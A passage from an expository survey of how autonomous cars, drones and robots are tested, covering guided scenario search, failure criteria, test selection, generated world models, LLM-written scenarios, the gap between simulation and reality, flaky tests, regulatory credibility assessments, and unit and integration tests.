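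In practice, searches usually work on a group of tests at once. In the braking experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, the algorithm worked with 20 scenarios at a time. It produced the next 20 by favouring the most dangerous scenarios, mixing their parameters and making small random changes.

In the stopping example, the engineers chose the detection delay themselves. The test shows what happens if detection takes 1.5 seconds, but not whether it ever does, and more tests of the same kind would not show that either. To find out, they would have to test the detector itself, which is the part of the vehicle that most needs testing if it is learned, by running it on simulated images or laser scans. The delay would then depend on the light, the pedestrian's clothes and the parked cars nearby.

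Sorokin and colleagues measured how many failures testing can miss when the simulator has no sensors and gives the system perfect perception. In three hours, a search in the sensorless simulator ran an average of 663 braking tests, but only 17 failures recurred when the team repeated them in a more detailed simulator with simulated laser scans. A search that used only the detailed simulator ran 360 tests and found 76 failures. In tests where another car cut in front, the first search found no failures that recurred, while the second found 129. The sensorless simulator also had simpler physics, so perfect perception may not explain the whole difference.

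### Does guided search beat random testing?

Guided testing often finds failures better than random testing does, but some of the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. A 2023 study reported that a tool called MORLOT beat random testing of a learned driving system. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It moves a pedestrian, steers the car in front and changes the weather while the test runs, and its reward increases as the tested car comes closer to breaking a requirement.

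Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the study and found that, by default, the software inferred collisions from the distances between objects and missed most of them during random testing. On a straight road, random testing found an average of 1.7 violations per run with this default setting. With the simulator's collision sensors switched on, it found 6.2, compared with 6.15 for MORLOT. The team then built a simpler learning agent with a single goal, which beat random testing in most of their scenarios.

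Guided search also did well in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which covers applications such as in-car assistants. In one set of tests on an assistant that used GPT-4o, guided search found 152 failures, random testing found 103 and combinatorial testing found 97. On a car-control task, however, combinatorial testing beat random testing. For robots, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) cites RIGAA, a search tool that found good tests faster than earlier search tools.

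A large number of failing tests may represent only a few distinct problems, because a search that finds one failure tends to keep testing similar conditions. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures in their braking tests by similar speeds, distances and braking. One method, which saved time by using a statistical model to predict some test results, found 164 failures on average, but these covered only 11% of the groups. The search in the detailed simulator found 76 failures, which covered 60%. Because a guided search concentrates its tests around failures, the share of its tests that fail doesn't estimate how often the vehicle would fail on the road.

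### What counts as a failure if nobody crashes?

Collisions are easy to detect with the right simulator settings, but most runs end without one, and engineers must decide whether the system performed well enough to pass. Sorokin and colleagues counted a braking test as failed if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. They counted a cut-in test as failed if the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both cars kept their speed, fell below half a second. These thresholds are reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, and different ones would change the number of failures.

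A car can satisfy any rule about distance by standing still, so testers also reward progress and must decide how much weight to give each. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, multiplies a car's score by 0.5 if it hits a pedestrian and by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly. Under the stricter of the benchmark's two sets of rules, two penalties for slowness lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. This weighting may be acceptable in a research competition, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a car is safe.

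Combined scores also don't show which skill a model lacks. On one simulator, Gao and colleagues found that two models both scored 0.46 overall, although one passed 51% of its turns and the other 68%. Much of that score depended on how the models handled scripted cars, some of which were deliberately steered at them.

A human driver's recorded behaviour can also serve as an oracle, but there is often more than one good way to drive. If the recorded driver overtook a cyclist and the tested car waits behind, both may be right. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop scores often penalise such alternatives. The planner study *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) therefore reports separate results for measures that depend on resembling the recording and those that don't.

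Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so testers don't need a correct answer for each test. They may not know exactly how a car should pass a pedestrian, but they can require that it not pass closer just because the sky is cloudier. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses guided search to look for pairs of runs that break such a rule. The method can't catch a car that passes too close in both runs.

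Some collisions are unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, no driver could stop in time, and a guided search will readily find such cases if its parameter ranges allow them. To account for this, Rong and colleagues control the time margin in each conflict. As they increased the margin in steps from zero to two seconds, the planner they tested succeeded increasingly often. They also record separately whether the intended conflict occurred and how the car responded, so that a run without the conflict doesn't count as a pass.

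### Skipping tests that will probably pass

A detailed simulation of one scenario can take several minutes, and many tests reveal no failures. Test selection saves time by predicting which tests are likely to reveal a failure and running only those. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, trained a model to predict from a road's shape whether a car would leave its lane. The model avoided half of the unnecessary tests. It selected 80% of the tests that would have revealed a failure and missed the other 20%. Of the selected tests, 65% revealed a failure.

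In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) got better results on 6,122 lane-keeping tests. Using only the road's shape, their best model identified 87% of the failing tests, and 91% of the failures it predicted were real. The typical failing road had a long straight followed by a sharp bend. Adding data on the car's steering and stability control raised the figures to 92% and 96%, but those data exist only once a test is running, so they can't help engineers decide whether to start it. The team had balanced the data so that half the tests failed. Failures are rarer in the full collection, so a larger share of the predicted failures would be false there.

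The driving programs in both studies were given the shape of the road and didn't have to recognise it in camera images. A learned system may leave its lane because of a shadow or a worn marking, which can't be predicted from a list of bends. Birchler and colleagues also found that a selection model trained on one driving program did worse on another. After developers retrain a detector, the old test results may therefore no longer show which tests are safe to skip.

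Engineers can also run a test in a faster, less detailed simulator instead of skipping it. SimFusion, a tool built by Sorokin and colleagues, learns to predict whether the fast and detailed simulators will give matching results for a scenario, and uses the detailed one only when they probably won't. In the braking tests, it found 247 failures in three hours, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator alone, and used a third fewer detailed runs. Its failures covered 94% of the groups. The tool first needs hours of paired runs to learn from, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. The team repeated a sample of braking tests that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20% failed in the detailed one.

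Much of SimFusion's improvement came simply from mixing the two simulators. In the highway scenario, it found 2.7 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but only 22% more than a version that chose between the simulators at random.

### Worlds rebuilt from recordings

Artists and engineers have to build each street in a conventional simulator, and the result still looks like a video game. A newer method reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from recordings of a real drive. The simulator can then show the street from positions the recording car never occupied, though the images are most reliable near the car's original path. Gao and colleagues used three such simulators, with a total of 269 turns.

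The results varied between simulators. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results, and on average they passed 64% of the turns there and 36% elsewhere. The turns differed too, so the simulators aren't responsible for the whole gap. But the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns in each simulator, which suggests that the turns were possible. A developer who tests in only one simulator could easily misjudge a model.

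### Worlds that a model generates

In 2025 and 2026, developers also began testing in worlds that a neural network generates as the test runs. The network, called a world model, learns from video to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the vehicle's planned movement. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes how to reproduce a failure this way. The test begins with a real recording from shortly before the event, so that the driving system has time to perceive the situation and respond. After that, the simulator moves the car as the system commands, and the world model generates what the cameras would see. Engineers can repeat the test on the next software version to check whether the failure still occurs.

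Image generation speed is still a constraint. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates images for seven cameras four times a second on two graphics processors. At that rate, a car travelling at 12 m/s moves 3 metres between images, which is too far to measure small detection delays in real time.

A more serious risk is that the generated world looks right but doesn't do what the driving system commands. If a planner commands a left turn and the generated car goes straight on, the test result is meaningless. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Vista's video was closer to real footage on two of three measures, but it showed the commanded manoeuvre, one of eight, only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for chance. On average, Vista's path stayed within half a lane's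 width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's did so for 3.2 seconds.

Newer world models are more accurate on at least some tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight versions of a robot-arm controller in its own world model and in a conventional simulator. The eight versions ranked in the same order in both, and their success rates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A different world model in the same study underestimated the success rates of the three best versions by 12 to 18 points, an error that could lead a developer to discard the best one.

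Some teams have compared world models with reality, which is a harder test. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving system ranked the same in its world model as in real cars, both for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight robot controllers using 100 hours of graphics-processor time. These results support using world models to choose between versions more than using them to find individual failures, because a simulator can rank systems correctly and still miss a situation in which the best one fails.

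### Language models that write scenarios and read results

Writing scenarios and reading logs still take a lot of human time, and a drone's log can contain hundreds of variables. AutoSimTest, a tool that Duvvuru and colleagues built for small drones, divides this work among four language-model agents. One drafts a scenario from a request such as "test a search-and-rescue mission", using about 200 real drone incidents. After a person checks the draft, two agents turn it into a flight plan and simulator settings. The fourth reads the flight logs, chooses the relevant variables, plots them and writes a report.

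The team generated 25 scenarios for five uses, including package delivery and farming. Two of the researchers judged all 25 relevant and useful, but noted that many were variations on avoiding obstacles. Every script passed automatic checks of its format and values. The log reader also identified the fault in all seven flights in which the team had disabled or disturbed a sensor. This is encouraging, but every log contained a fault, so the team could not measure how often the log reader would raise a false alarm. The team used small models from 2024, and current models might do considerably better.

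The team also found that the simulators could not run everything the agents wrote, a problem that a better language model would not fix. One river-rescue scenario called for a drowning person's movements, which the drone simulators did not support. Three developers who tried the scenario writer found its scenarios realistic but said the simulators would need major improvements to run them.

Two of the same researchers have since proposed a more ambitious system. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) would connect the whole testing campaign in a loop. A language model turns a developer's request into a structured scenario that people can review and that isn't tied to a particular simulator. A second step translates the scenario for the team's simulator. The run produces a "scenario trace", which puts the drone's measurements and the changes in its surroundings on one timeline.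 A language model then uses the trace to suggest why something went wrong and which tests to run next.

In one example, a drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses the person near dense trees just as the wind gusts and the satellite positioning signal weakens. Any of the three could be responsible. The testing system would propose variations, such as a stronger gust, a different route for the person or an earlier loss of signal, and the results would help separate the causes.

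AutonomyLens is an early design and reports no test results. Practitioners interviewed for the paper forecast that automation of this kind would save 50% to 80% of validation effort. The paper also lists unsolved problems. A language model may give a confident explanation for a failure that had several causes, so the paper calls for every explanation to cite specific moments in the trace and for every suggested test to be capable of disproving the explanation. The same measurement can mean different things in different phases of a flight or after a software update. The system also needs a rule for choosing the next test and for stopping, because a loop that can always generate another variation could use up the budget without settling whether the drone meets its requirements.

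## When does a simulated result hold in the real world?

A simulated test can mislead engineers in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, where the vehicle fails in simulation but would pass the same test in reality, so engineers look for a fault that exists only in the simulator. It can also give false confidence, where the vehicle passes in simulation but would fail in reality, so the fault stays in the vehicle. Both errors come from the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

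How often a simulator agrees with reality is a poor guide to how often it misses real failures or reports false ones. Suppose the delivery vehicle would fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios on real streets, and its simulator catches 16 of those failures but wrongly reports a failure in 49 of the other 980.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 16 | 49 (false alarms) |
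| Passes in simulation | 4 (false confidence) | 931 |

The simulator is right almost 95% of the time, but three quarters of the failures it reports are false alarms, and it misses a fifth of real failures. Only 4 of its 935 passes are wrong, mostly because the vehicle rarely fails. If the vehicle failed half the scenarios in reality and the simulator kept the same error rates, about 17% of the passes would be wrong.

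To fill in such a table, engineers have to run the same tests in simulation and in the real world. The three experiments below did this with complete driving systems, and two of the experiments used model cars.

### A full-size car on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They scanned a test site in California and rebuilt it in a simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the hesitation lasted. A test failed if the pedestrian's centre came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper.

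The team simulated 1,294 versions, of which 2% failed. They chose two failing tests and five passing ones and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Five of the eight track runs of the failing tests were unsafe, including one collision. Of the 15 runs of the passing tests, 14 were safe. The other was a near miss, in a test the team had chosen because its settings were close to those of known failures.

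Three of the eight predicted failures were false alarms if each run is counted separately, but none were if runs are grouped by test, because each of the two failing tests produced at least two unsafe runs. The counts differ because the same track test can turn out differently each time it is run. In one test, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of that variation probably came from the equipment, since an operator had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

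Replayed logs showed why the car had been unsafe. Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In four of the six unsafe runs, however, the planner was at fault because it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. Simulators can probably reproduce such planning faults more easily than missed detections, because planning faults depend less on what the street looks like.

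The team also fed the timings from four track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They measured the worst mismatch between two paths on a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

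Eight runs of two tests are too few to give a general failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, five failures out of eight would fit a true rate anywhere between about 25% and 90%. The number of runs is small because eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Disturbed images on a model car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran many more tests by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. Three neural networks, called DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered it by camera alone. The team disturbed the images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. Each network drove one simulated lap and one real lap under every condition, making 285 pairs. The team scored how badly each lap went by where the car left the track and whether it recovered.

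The score was the same in simulation and reality in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%, so false confidence was the more common problem. In a follow-up analysis of 86 tests that had passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real track. This rate is much higher than the one unsafe run in 15 that Fremont and colleagues found, partly because many of the disturbances were strong enough to make the networks fail often.

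Deliberate attacks had the opposite effect. The team computed a faint pattern that, added to every camera image, pushed a network to steer to one side. In 16 of 36 pairs of laps, the attack was less harmful in reality than in simulation, and it was never more harmful. Chauffeur left the track in eight of 12 attacked laps in simulation, but in none of 12 in reality. The team's explanation is that noise and variation in real images weaken the pattern. But they had trained separate versions of each network for simulation and reality, so differences between the versions may account for some of the gap.

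The distributions of the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and in the real world, but the cars followed measurably different paths. An engineer who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulation was faithful.

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real track. In simulation, they ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured its uncertainty by how much the answers varied. Repeating only the 42 more uncertain passes would have caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures. They also tried choosing by the car's position on the track, but that did not help. The result is promising, but it comes from one small track, and the team did not report trying the method on a second set of tests.

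### One small car, four kinds of test

These experiments showed that results can fail to transfer, but not which part of the simulation was responsible. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to identify the cause by replacing one part of reality at a time. They tested a small car with a camera and a depth sensor in four ways, on indoor tracks with obstacles.

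| Kind of test | What drives | What the system senses |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | A simulated car | A simulated room |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The real car | A simulated room |
| Mixed reality | The real car | The real room, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real test | The real car | The real room and real obstacles |

In the two middle kinds of test, motion-capture cameras track the real car, and the simulator draws the scene from the car's current position.

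The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that used only camera images and was trained on 50 laps of real driving in the first of two rooms. The modular system found obstacles by grouping nearby points in the depth data, then passed the obstacles to a conventional planner. Its obstacle detection was not learned, so learning cannot explain the obstacles it missed.

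Both systems passed every run of an easy scenario with obstacles on straight sections. A harder scenario had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The team then moved to a second room with a different floor, background and track. The table shows how many runs failed.

| System and scenario | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
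| End-to-end, harder scenario | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder scenario | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the same track, the simulator produced only false alarms for the end-to-end system and false confidence for the modular one. For the end-to-end system, the errors changed from false alarms in the familiar room to false confidence in the new one. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the gap with a simple rule, such as assuming that the simulator is a bit too strict.

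The false alarms in the first room probably came from the images, because the network had learned from real pictures and the simulated ones looked different. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs support this explanation, because the real car did the driving and still failed all five times.

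In the new room, the real surroundings no longer resembled the training images. The team suggests that the network was not exposed to this change in simulation because the simulator's visuals were static. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolated the effect.

The modular system let the team test whether perception was causing the failures. They bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the true position of every obstacle, for eight runs in simulation and eight in reality. All 16 succeeded, and the real and simulated paths were 0.25 metres apart, compared with 1.37 metres when the system had to detect the obstacles itself. The planner and motors therefore worked, and the failures came from perception, which detected some obstacles too late on the real track. The simulated sensor data was too clean to cause this problem. Engineers can't run the same check on an end-to-end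 system because it has no point at which they could insert the true positions.

The sample is small. If the four failures had been distributed at random among the modular system's 16 simulated and real runs, all four would have been in simulation, or all four in the real world, about 8% of the time. The mixed-reality runs make chance a less likely explanation, because they had the same number of collisions and lane departures as the real runs, and the collisions were at the same obstacle.

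Mixed reality matched real driving best because it left almost everything real, including the car's motion, the light, the floor and the sensor noise. In the harder scenario, the end-to-end car's path differed from its real-world path by 0.3 metres in mixed reality and by more than 3 metres in pure simulation. Keeping so much real also makes mixed reality less flexible, because it needs the real car and a space with tracking equipment, and it can't easily show a street that looks very different from the car's surroundings. The added obstacles were also slightly out of place, especially when two of them were far from the car.

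Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed a different error. The simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. Using the real car was bound to fix this, but it changed the verdicts little because most of the problems were in perception.

These tests all took place indoors, at low speed, with one model car and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though to a different degree. They recommend simulation for broad early testing, followed by vehicle-in-the-loop or mixed-reality runs of the critical or failing cases. Repeating failures this way would expose false alarms, but developers also need to repeat some of the passes to discover false confidence, where a system passes only in simulation.

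### What 235 studies measured

Full comparisons of this kind are rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving, published since 2018. Of these, 179 propose a way to narrow the gap, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones. More studies report sensor data or perception results (107) and driving behaviour, such as speed (96), than safety outcomes, such as collisions (34). Only eight report pass/fail results or how often the system had to hand over control.

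A difference between simulated and real images affects a test's result only if it changes what the system detects, then how it drives, and finally whether it passes. Much more realistic images may not change how the system drives, so they may not make the test more trustworthy. A small timing error can still change whether the system passes. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 1.2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if the simulator delivers images a tenth of a second too early, the simulated car may stop just short of a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

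To follow such a chain, researchers have to measure several of its links in the same experiment. The review found 61 studies that report at least two of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), but only three of them report all four. It could not determine how many of the 61 traced a difference from one link to the next.

Only eight of the 235 studies tested a complete end-to-end system, compared with 29 that tested a complete modular one. 188 of the studies released no code, data or other material, so other teams can't reuse any paired runs they contain. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers from one database, so it misses any comparisons that companies haven't published. It recommends shared benchmarks made of paired runs, with a full count of passes and failures in both simulation and the real world.

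### Tests that change their verdict

Comparisons become harder still if a test is flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing was changed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites work by Amini and colleagues that found flaky tests to be quite common in driving simulation. One possible cause is the timing of messages between the simulator and the driving software. If a message arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous run, the car may brake one simulation step later, and each subsequent step then starts from a slightly different position.

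Variation between simulation runs can come from outside the simulator. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but five simulations with identical settings produced different paths. The variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

Teams usually discard flaky tests or run them several times. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from only a few runs. Repetition works if the team can run the test enough times. A test that fails 30% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about 17% of the time. Reporting the share of runs that failed is therefore more informative than reporting a single verdict.

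Discarding flaky tests is riskier, because the real vehicle may be just as inconsistent. Fremont and colleagues suggest that large variation in simulation can be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes. If the planner switches back and forth between yielding and going first, a few milliseconds may decide the outcome on a real street as well. Repeating a test also doesn't correct errors that are the same in every run. If a simulator always makes pedestrians too easy to see, software that passes for that reason will keep passing however often the test is repeated.

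### Do more simulators help?

The same test often gives different results in different simulators. In one example from Sorokin and colleagues, a neural network steered a car along a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in a simulator called Udacity but left it in two others, BeamNG and Donkey.

Their tool, MultiSim, uses such disagreements when searching for failures. It runs every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads where the car does badly in both to a similar degree. The team repeated a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, and 47% for a search in a single simulator.

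The comparison with a single simulator is less favourable to MultiSim than it looks. A failure found with a single simulator had to recur in two others, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. Udacity and Donkey are also built with the same game engine, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated simulators. The check did not use a real car.

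Requiring simulators to agree on failures reduces false alarms but can increase false confidence. If only one of three simulators reproduces the sensor noise that delays a detector, a majority vote will discard a real failure. In the experiment with the small modular car, extra simulators with equally clean sensor data would have agreed on the wrong verdict. A safety team does better to treat a failure in a single simulator as a reason for a physical test than to filter it out as an error.

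SimFusion saves time by running some tests in a fast simulator and others in a detailed one, which depends on predicting when the two will agree. To train the tool, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving software Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for a motion planner called FrenetiX. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all of the matches were passes. According to the paper's text, the fast simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite.

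A classifier learned from these pairs to estimate the probability of agreement, and SimFusion relies on the fast simulator only if this estimate exceeds 80%. Agreement is easier to predict than the car's behavior because the answer is yes or no. Across three driving scenarios, the tool found an average of 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. Collecting the training pairs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Including this time, spread over six test campaigns, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the 99 seconds needed by a method that predicts how dangerous each scenario will be.

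These gains are in finding failures, and a pass in the fast simulator is still weak evidence. In a spot check with FrenetiX, 16% of the tests that passed in the fast simulator failed in the detailed one, a little below the share in the braking tests. The detailed simulator also determines every final result, so SimFusion can't reveal an error that both simulators share.

In principle, a developer could train the same kind of classifier to predict when a simulator's results will match a real car's, but each training pair would require a real run. At the pace of the track team in California, 592 real runs would take more than three weeks, and the car's software might have changed by then.

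### Using a simulator that is known to be wrong

A simulator with a known error can still help to estimate average performance. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to a method called Sim2Val, which combines a few tests run both in the real world and in simulation with many run only in simulation, using a statistical technique called control variates. A simple version works as follows. Suppose a car stops an average of 3.0 metres short of a dummy in 20 track tests, and 3.8 metres short in simulations of the same tests. In 1,000 further simulated tests, drawn from the same range of situations, the average is 4.5 metres. Based on the paired tests, the simulator appears to overestimate the distance by 0.8 metres, so the corrected estimate is 4.5 − 0.8 = 3.7 metres.

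This estimate is more precise than one from the 20 track tests alone if tests with large margins on the track also tend to have large margins in simulation. If the two are unrelated, the simulator adds only noise. The correction applies only to averages, so it can't identify the single test in which the real car would hit the dummy. It may also fail in a new setting. For the small end-to-end car, a correction worked out in the first room would have shifted the estimate in the wrong direction in the second.

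How much the reality gap matters depends on the decision the simulation supports. A developer comparing two software versions needs the simulation only to reproduce their real-world ranking, which some newer world models have done. A developer looking for failures can tolerate false alarms if they are easy to check. Releasing a vehicle on the strength of simulated passes requires much more of the simulation, because the main danger is that the vehicle passes in simulation but fails on the road.

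### What regulators ask for

Rules for automated vehicles allow for imperfect simulators, but manufacturers are expected to show, through a credibility assessment, that a simulator is good enough for its intended use. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum for vehicle regulations, has published guidelines that cover these assessments. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and call for a justification whenever someone applies the simulator to situations outside that comparison.

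A 2022 European Union regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) requires a credibility assessment from manufacturers that rely on simulation. They have to document the assumptions and limits of their simulation tools, the data behind the tools and how well the simulated results match physical tests.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car may be given the exact position of everything. This is reasonable for judging how a car brakes or steers once it has detected something. It provides no evidence about detection itself, including the late detection that the small modular car's simulator failed to show.

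It is harder to decide how much mismatch is acceptable. A manufacturer might show that simulated braking distances are within 5% of real ones on dry roads. That would support claims about braking on dry roads, but not about recognising pedestrians in the rain. The 2026 review calls on researchers to turn the general aims of such assessments into measurable limits for specific claims. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, is working on a common way to exchange information about simulation quality, but had not released a standard by October 2026.

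A credibility assessment can also go out of date. Suppose the developers of the delivery vehicle show that its detector performs equally well on real and simulated pedestrians, then retrain it. The new network may rely on a detail, such as the texture of clothing, that the simulator draws badly and the old network did not use. The safest response is to repeat every physical comparison after every update, but few teams could do that. The review proposes experiments in which researchers make controlled changes to a vehicle or simulator, repeat only some of the comparisons, and count the wrong verdicts that this smaller set misses.

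## What can unit and integration tests catch?

Unit tests check single parts of a system, and integration tests check connected parts. Neither needs a simulated town, so a team can run thousands of them whenever someone changes the code. A failure usually points to a small part of the system.

### Faults in hand-written parts

These tests work best where someone can write down the right answer. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that would suit a unit test. The driving software receives signals from its own perception and from an external source. When the perception message was out of date, the code deleted the external signals instead of the perception signals. A test could supply an old perception message and a fresh external one, then check which signals remain.

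Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, the ROS documentation advises developers to keep calculations apart from messaging code so they can test the calculations alone. It also advises them to replace hardware with simple stand-ins, and to write a test that reproduces a bug before they fix it. That test will then fail if the bug returns.

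Drones have similar faults. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a study of 569 issues in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots. The drone-specific bugs included misused formulas, faulty initialisation and parameter limits that allowed negative values. Developers can check for all of these without flying. The bugs also included mismatches between software and hardware, which tests that use a stand-in for the hardware could easily miss.

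Other faults appear only when parts are connected. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 such bugs from ten projects. Of these, 83 arose between programs, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings. Eight were mismatched names; for example, a laser publishes "laser_scan" but the receiving program listens for "scan". The table pairs four of the other bugs with a test that could expose each.

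| Fault | Effect | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs used different time formats | A crash when the code compared two times | Send one message from the first program to the second |
| Code treated a position command as a velocity | The steering did not follow commands accurately | Command an angle and read the result |
| The calibration data did not match the camera | A flat floor appeared as a slope | Replay a recording of a flat floor |
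| One function deleted a map that another was reading | A crash | Send a new map and a laser scan together, many times |

The last test needs many repetitions because the crash depends on the order in which messages arrive. A program can pass hundreds of runs on a developer's computer and still crash on a busy one. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews timing tools for driving software, including some that measure the delay from sensor to command or detect missed deadlines. It concludes that each tool strengthens one layer of the software, but no combination of them yet guarantees the safety of the whole system.

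Timing faults can also cause position errors. A robot measures where an obstacle is relative to its sensor, and to place the obstacle on a map, it must know where it was itself at that moment. *EasyNav* (2026), which describes a robot navigation system, explains that this information may arrive after the software needs it. The software that maintains the map therefore accepts an earlier position, normally at most 20 milliseconds old. A car travelling at 12 m/s would move 24 centimetres in that time. Because the limit is explicit, engineers can test it by delaying the position data and checking how far the obstacle shifts on the map.

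The faults listed in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) include missing or incorrect conversions between coordinate frames and errors in physical units. If a program expects metres but receives a distance in centimetres, a range check may not catch the error because the value is still a valid number, but an integration test with an obstacle at a known position would.

### When the part is learned

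A planner fails a unit test if it gives one wrong answer, but a detector can't be held to that standard because every detector misses some people. Developers instead unit-test a detector by scoring it on held-out data, which are labelled images they kept out of training. The detector passes if its overall score meets a minimum they set, such as finding at least 98% of pedestrians.

A detector can have a good average score and still be dangerously weak in one condition. Suppose the held-out images contain 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in heavy rain. If the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in dry weather and 20% of those in rain, it misses 98 + 40 = 138 in total. It still finds 98.6% of all pedestrians, so it can pass a test that checks only the average. Engineers therefore split the data by condition and set a limit on the miss rate for each.

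Splitting the data leaves less in each group. Even if the 200 rainy images were independent, 40 misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to 26%. The images may not be independent, because a camera taking 20 frames a second can produce 200 images of one person in ten seconds. The score would then depend mostly on that person and be a poor measure of the effect of rain. Engineers need to count how many different people, streets and rainstorms the images cover, as well as the images themselves.

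Labels also cost money, and metamorphic tests need fewer of them because they compare the outputs of two runs. Darkening an image slightly should not move the detector's boxes, and mirroring the image should mirror the boxes. If a network that steers from camera images turns right on the original image, it should turn left on the mirrored one.

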